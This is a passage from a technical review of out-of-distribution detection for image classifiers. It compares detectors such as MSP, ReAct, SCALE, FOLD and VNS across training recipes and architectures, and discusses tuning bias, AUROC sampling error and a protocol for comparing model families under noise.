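*One Model, Many Behaviors* reports both parts, averaged over its 56 models. For MSP, $A_c$ was 0.907 and $A_w$ was 0.677. At those values, a classifier with 90% accuracy would have an AUROC of 0.88 and one with 60% accuracy would have 0.82, even if the two were equally good at separating each kind of ID image from OOD images. For the Gram score, both parts were 0.897, so accuracy would not affect AUROC in this way. Whether a detector should be penalized for flagging misclassified images depends on the choice of target, but a comparison should at least report the classifiers' accuracies.

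### 56 ways to train one network

*One Model, Many Behaviors* isolates the effect of training by comparing 56 models with the same architecture, ResNet-50, and the same training images, ImageNet. Their developers had not optimised any of them for OOD detection. Some models used adversarial training of various strengths, which alters training images to fool the network. Others used data augmentation, learned from altered copies of the same picture before learning labels, or followed newer recipes that combine several techniques.

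The researchers applied 21 detectors to every model, with eight OOD sets in four groups:

- **Near:** SSB-hard and NINCO, whose classes resemble ImageNet's.
- **Far:** iNaturalist, textures and OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs.
- **Extreme:** MNIST digits and FashionMNIST clothing.
- **Synthetic:** artificial images that test for specific weaknesses, such as a failure to notice a broken sensor.

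Many researchers had assumed that a more accurate classifier also detects unfamiliar inputs better. These nine models show how poorly that assumption held. Each AUROC is an average over all the detectors and OOD sets:

| Training | ID accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Strong adversarial training | 54.6% | 0.706 |
| Images repainted in other styles | 60.2% | 0.847 |
| Ordinary training | 75.9% | 0.889 |
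| AutoAugment (automatically chosen alterations) | 77.5% | 0.895 |
| MixUp (blends of two images and their labels) | 77.6% | 0.841 |
| CutMix (patches pasted from other images) | 78.6% | 0.797 |
| timm A1 (a newer combined recipe) | 80.1% | 0.847 |
| timm A1h (a variant of A1) | 80.2% | 0.757 |
| TorchVision 2 (MixUp, CutMix and other techniques) | 80.9% | 0.743 |

Among all 56 models, AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to the level of the original ResNet-50, 76.2%, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08. Over the whole range it was 0.04, which would suggest no relationship if the data were not plotted. The models below 76.2% are mainly adversarially trained, so the rise may reflect the strength of that training more than accuracy itself.

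Having the same accuracy does not make two models equivalent either. The two timm recipes differ by only 0.01 percentage points in accuracy but nine points in AUROC. The model trained on repainted images has the same AUROC as timm A1, although its accuracy is 20 points lower.

Training also changed which detector did best. With iNaturalist as the OOD set, the researchers measured the FPR95 of the largest logit and of ReAct, which clips large activations:

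| Training | Largest logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct was far better on the ordinary model and worse on the TorchVision 2 model. MixUp and CutMix shortened the feature vectors and made their lengths vary less. The TorchVision 2 model went further, with more than a hundred times the ordinary model's share of near-zero activations. The uneven activations that ReAct exploits also changed as the features shrank. A small feature norm can therefore come from the training recipe rather than from an unfamiliar image.

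(The FPR95 values in this section probably treat OOD images as the positive class, as Zhang and colleagues do, because the studies use their benchmark.)

An analysis of variance attributed 34% of the variation in AUROC to the group of OOD data, 10% to the model alone, 7% to the detector alone and 21% to the pairing of model and detector. As an example of a pairing effect, suppose detector X scores 0.9 on model A and 0.7 on model B, while detector Y scores 0.7 on A and 0.9 on B. Both detectors and both models average 0.8, so all the variation comes from how they are paired. Without the near-OOD sets, on which most detectors struggled, the pairing effect rose to about a third.

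The researchers then ranked the 21 detectors on each model. SCALE, which rescales activations before computing the energy score, had the best mean rank, 5.2, so on a typical model about four other detectors beat it. The Gram score was close behind at 6.5 and was more consistent. SCALE, ReAct and ASH all did their best or nearly their best on the ordinary ResNet-50, the model on which developers usually test new detectors, so a comparison on that model alone favours them.

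Four vision transformers trained only on ImageNet were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detection. Detectors that reshape activations did much worse on the transformers, while detectors based on distances or on joint statistics of the features held up better.

### Comparisons across architectures

Two other 2026 studies varied the architecture. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduces FOLD, a detector that measures how sharply the energy score curves as the features change. If a classifier gives class $k$ the probability $p_k$ and has the weight vector $w_k$ for that class, the amount of curvature works out as

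$$S(x) = \sum_k p_k \lVert w_k \rVert^2 - \Big\lVert \sum_k p_k w_k \Big\rVert^2 .$$

The score is the spread of the weight vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities. With two classes whose weight vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the score is 0.5 when the classifier gives each class 50%, and 0.02 when it gives one class 99%. An input scores highest when the classifier divides the probability evenly between classes with very different weight vectors.

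Long feature vectors push the probabilities towards 0 and 1, which hides the curvature, so FOLD first divides the features by $\lVert \phi \rVert^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the length completely, as Mahalanobis++ does, and smaller values keep some of it.

The researchers compared FOLD with eleven older detectors on four convolutional architectures, with ImageNet as ID and the near and far sets above as OOD. These are the AUROCs for some of them:

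| Detector | RegNet | DenseNet | Wide ResNet | ResNeXt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.928 | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.848 | 0.862 |
| ReAct | 0.849 | 0.838 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.855 |
| ASH | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.878 | 0.889 | 0.845 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.917 | 0.729 | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.838 |
| FOLD | 0.938 | 0.835 | 0.855 | 0.851 | 0.870 |
| FOLD with ASH | 0.869 | 0.849 | 0.880 | 0.886 | 0.871 |

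FOLD with ASH has the best average, but it leads the best older detector, the largest logit, by less than one point. The differences within the columns are much larger. ASH was the worst of the older detectors on RegNet and the best on Wide ResNet and ResNeXt. The energy score did ten points better on RegNet than on DenseNet, but this does not show that the RegNet design makes detection easier, because the networks may also differ in size, accuracy and training recipe.

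Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, included transformers. Their detector, VNS, asks how much a new input would add to the diversity of each training class. It builds on the Vendi score, which counts the distinct items in a collection and treats similar items as partly the same. In the version they use for single classes,

$$\text{VS}_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2} , \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{\hat{\phi}_i^\top \hat{\phi}_j}{N} ,$$

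where $\hat{\phi}_i$ is the feature vector of item $i$, scaled to length one, and $N$ is the number of items. Two identical vectors have a Vendi score of 1, and two perpendicular ones have a score of 2. Adding a perpendicular vector to 100 identical ones raises the score from 1 to 1.02, while adding another identical one leaves it at 1. VNS computes an approximation of this increase for the most likely classes, weights each by the classifier's probability, and sometimes subtracts a similar measure for the training set as a whole.

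Pasarkar and Dieng tested VNS on a ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, using the same five OOD sets as the FOLD study. VNS had the highest average AUROC across the three networks, 0.885. Relative Mahalanobis distance with normalised features came second at 0.868. MSP reached 0.817, SCALE 0.767 and ASH 0.621.

SCALE ranked first across ResNet-50 recipes but scored below the simplest baseline when two of the three networks were transformers. It still beat VNS on the ResNet-50. ASH scored 0.887 on an ImageNet ResNet-50 in the FOLD study. If it did as well on the ResNet-50 here, it must have averaged about 0.49 on the two transformers, which is chance level.

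VNS also had an advantage over most of its rivals, because it combines features with class probabilities. Pasarkar and Dieng checked this by adding the same kind of probability weighting to the relative Mahalanobis distance:

| Network | VNS | Weighted Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.893 | 0.881 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.875 | 0.884 |
| Swin-T | 0.888 | 0.885 |

The weighting removed about nine-tenths of VNS's average lead, so most of that lead came from using two kinds of information rather than from measuring diversity. VNS was still much faster, taking 0.78 milliseconds per image on the ResNet-50, including the classifier's own computation, compared with 65 milliseconds for the unweighted Mahalanobis detector.

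Detectors also differ in how much training data they need to keep. MSP needs none, while VNS needs some from every class. But VNS did as well with 1% of the ImageNet training images as with all of them.

### Tuning

Most detectors have settings that a developer must choose, and more extensive tuning can decide a close comparison. *One Model, Many Behaviors* retuned the detectors for each model because the published defaults suit ordinary training, but it tried more settings for some detectors than for others: 42 combinations for GEN, a score computed from the class probabilities, seven for ASH, six for ReAct and one for MSP, which has nothing to tune.

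The more settings are tried for a detector, the more likely one is to score well by chance. Suppose 42 settings are equally good, and random error in the tuning data shifts each measured AUROC independently with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of the 42 will then appear about 0.07 better than it is. Real settings are evaluated on the same tuning images, so their errors are correlated and the exaggeration is smaller. Testing on new data removes the exaggeration, but a detector with more settings to try may still end up with a better one. A fair comparison therefore tries the same number of settings for every detector, or at least reports how many were tried for each.

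The tuning data must also be separate from the test data. In the FOLD study, the ImageNet tuning set contained 1,763 OpenImage-O images, and the remaining OpenImage-O images were one of the five test sets. The two parts shared no classes, but they came from the same collection, and Lee and Kang found that a classifier can learn to recognise a collection instead of unfamiliarity. Because FOLD had only one setting to choose, tuning could fit it to the collection only slightly, but a detector with many settings could be fitted more closely.

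Pasarkar and Dieng used no real OOD images for tuning, instead choosing the settings that best separated training images from Gaussian noise, with every pixel drawn independently. None of their test sets contained such noise, so the tuning did not inflate the results. However, they acknowledge that random noise may not resemble the inputs a deployed system receives. Tuning on noise may have suited some detectors better than others, which could partly explain why SCALE and ASH did so badly.

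If the test also uses Gaussian noise, the same tuning creates a bias. Suppose a detector has two settings, and an untuned rival has none:

| | Gaussian noise | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, setting 1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Detector, setting 2 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Untuned rival | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Tuning on Gaussian noise selects setting 1, which beats the rival on Gaussian noise but loses by ten points on new classes, where setting 2 would have won. A researcher who wants to test detectors on noise should therefore tune them on something else.

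AutoFOLD, a version of FOLD, needs no OOD data for tuning. It takes a held-out ID image and deletes the logit of the correct class. If the logits are 8, 3 and 2 and the first class is correct, the classifier's confidence is 99%. Without the first logit, the other two classes get 73% and 27%, as if the image belonged to none of the known classes. AutoFOLD tries 100 values of $\alpha$ and keeps the one that best separates the original images from these altered versions.

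AutoFOLD matched FOLD exactly on CIFAR-10. Averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, its AUROC was 0.862, compared with 0.872 for FOLD. ReAct (0.863) and nearest neighbours (0.862) scored about the same as AutoFOLD, so FOLD's lead over these older detectors depended on having OOD images for tuning. The drop was larger on ImageNet when the method was combined with ReAct, with AUROC falling from 0.880 to 0.839.

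Deleting a logit may be a poor way to choose $\alpha$, which controls how much of the feature norm the score keeps. The deletion leaves the feature vector unchanged, so the altered image has the same norm as the original and can't be used to test whether real unfamiliar images have smaller norms. Removing the norm completely lowered FOLD's AUROC from 0.887 to 0.622 with the 200-class subset as in-distribution data, but gave the best result on CIFAR-10.

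### Sampling error and random seeds

An AUROC measured on a small test set can be far from the true value. With 100 ID and 100 OOD inputs there are 10,000 pairs, but each input appears in 100 of them, so the pairs are not independent. A standard approximation for the standard error (SE) with $n$ inputs in each group and an AUROC of $A$ is

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n^2} ,$$

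$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A} , \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A} .$$

$Q_1$ estimates the probability that two random OOD inputs both outscore the same ID input, and $Q_2$ the probability that one OOD input outscores two random ID inputs. For $A = 0.80$ and $n = 100$, $Q_1$ is 0.667 and $Q_2$ is 0.711, so

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.16 + 2.64 + 7.04}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.031 .$$

A 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.74 to 0.86. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be only 0.004. With 1,000 inputs in each group, the standard error without that assumption is about 0.010.

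Testing two detectors on the same inputs makes their difference easier to measure, because an unusually hard set of images lowers both scores. Suppose the detectors score 0.80 and 0.84 with 100 inputs per group. If they are tested on separate inputs, the standard error of the difference is 0.042, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Using the same inputs, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two estimates, reduces the standard error to about 0.019, which is about half the gap.

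More test inputs do not remove the effect of the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Suppose a detector's AUROC is 0.91, 0.96 and 0.50 on networks trained with three seeds. The average, 0.79, is not close to any of them, and its standard error is 0.15. A developer needs to know that the detector was useless on one of the three networks, so the comparison should list every result.

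Raw measurements can vary a good deal between seeds. The FOLD study trained three CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and measured how sharply the loss curved on house numbers. The largest curvature averaged 6,978, with a standard deviation of 1,680. But the study had only one network for the full ImageNet dataset.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* also uses only one network per recipe, so some of the differences between recipes could be due to chance. As a rough check, two of its models had essentially ordinary training, and their average FPR95s were 42.1% and 42.3%, a much smaller difference than the gaps between recipes. But averaging over 21 detectors and eight OOD sets hides much of the variation, and results for a single detector could be less stable.

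### A protocol for comparing model families

A researcher who wants to compare families under noise could proceed as follows, after tuning every detector with equal budgets and without test data:

1. Fix the training data. Every model should learn from the same inputs, including any pretraining. A network pretrained on a large web collection may already have learned the supposedly unknown classes.
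2. Match the models' accuracy on clean ID inputs, or report it beside every result, together with the training recipe. An autoencoder has no classification accuracy, but the researcher can report how much of the variation in held-out ID inputs it fails to reconstruct.
3. Add the noise before preprocessing, and measure σ in units of the training data's standard deviation. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, σ = 0.4 means noise of 0.1. Preprocessing matters because a model that averages each block of four pixels halves independent noise, while one that uses the full image receives all of it. A real camera adds its noise before either step.
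4. Run designs A, B and C over a range of σ: noise as the thing to detect, noise on every input, and noise only on ID inputs. At σ = 0, design A must give an AUROC of 0.5, and designs B and C must agree, which helps to catch mistakes in the code. In recordings, clean and faulty inputs must also come from the same timesteps.
5. Train each model with several seeds, and give every model the same noisy copies of the same inputs.
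6. Report the whole curve for each design, the false-alarm rate at a threshold set on clean inputs, and an interval for each difference. Repeatedly drawing random samples of the test inputs, with replacement, gives such an interval if all the models use the same sample each time.

### Two families whose curves cross

Suppose the protocol compares a hypothetical autoencoder and transformer that both follow the earlier residual model with 100 components. New classes shift the autoencoder's residual by a squared distance of 50 and the transformer's by 30. But the transformer's developers trained it to be less sensitive to noise, so 10% of the noise variance reaches its residual, while all of it reaches the autoencoder's.

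Each cell gives the autoencoder's result first and the transformer's second. The last column is the share of ID inputs flagged when the threshold flags 5% of clean ones:

| σ | Design A | Design B | Design C | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.98, 0.91 | 0.98, 0.91 | 5%, 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.87, 0.55 | 0.95, 0.90 | 0.83, 0.88 | 50%, 7% |
| 1 | above 0.99, 0.68 | 0.87, 0.89 | 0.07, 0.80 | 99.9%, 18% |
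| 2 | above 0.99, 0.95 | 0.68, 0.83 | below 0.01, 0.35 | 100%, 78% |

The autoencoder is better at detecting a failing sensor at every noise level in design A. For finding new classes when every input is noisy, the autoencoder is better up to σ ≈ 0.9 and the transformer is better beyond that. When only familiar inputs are noisy, the curves cross at σ ≈ 0.4.

Benchmark designers could therefore make either family score higher in design B by choosing the noise levels. Averaged over σ = 0 and 0.5, the autoencoder scores higher, 0.97 to 0.90. Over all four levels the averages are nearly equal, 0.87 and 0.88, even though the two families differ by 15 points at σ = 2.

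False-alarm rates can also change which model is preferable. At σ = 0.5 in design B, the autoencoder has the higher AUROC but flags half of all familiar inputs at its original threshold, compared with 7% for the transformer. An operator who cannot recalibrate would probably prefer the transformer even in this setting.

Near the crossing point, a small test cannot show which family has the higher AUROC. At σ = 1 in design B, the AUROCs differ by 0.02. Testing each family on its own 100 inputs per group gives that difference a standard error of about 0.035. Testing both families on the same 1,000 inputs per group, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two estimates, reduces the standard error to about 0.008, which is small enough to show that the transformer's AUROC is higher.
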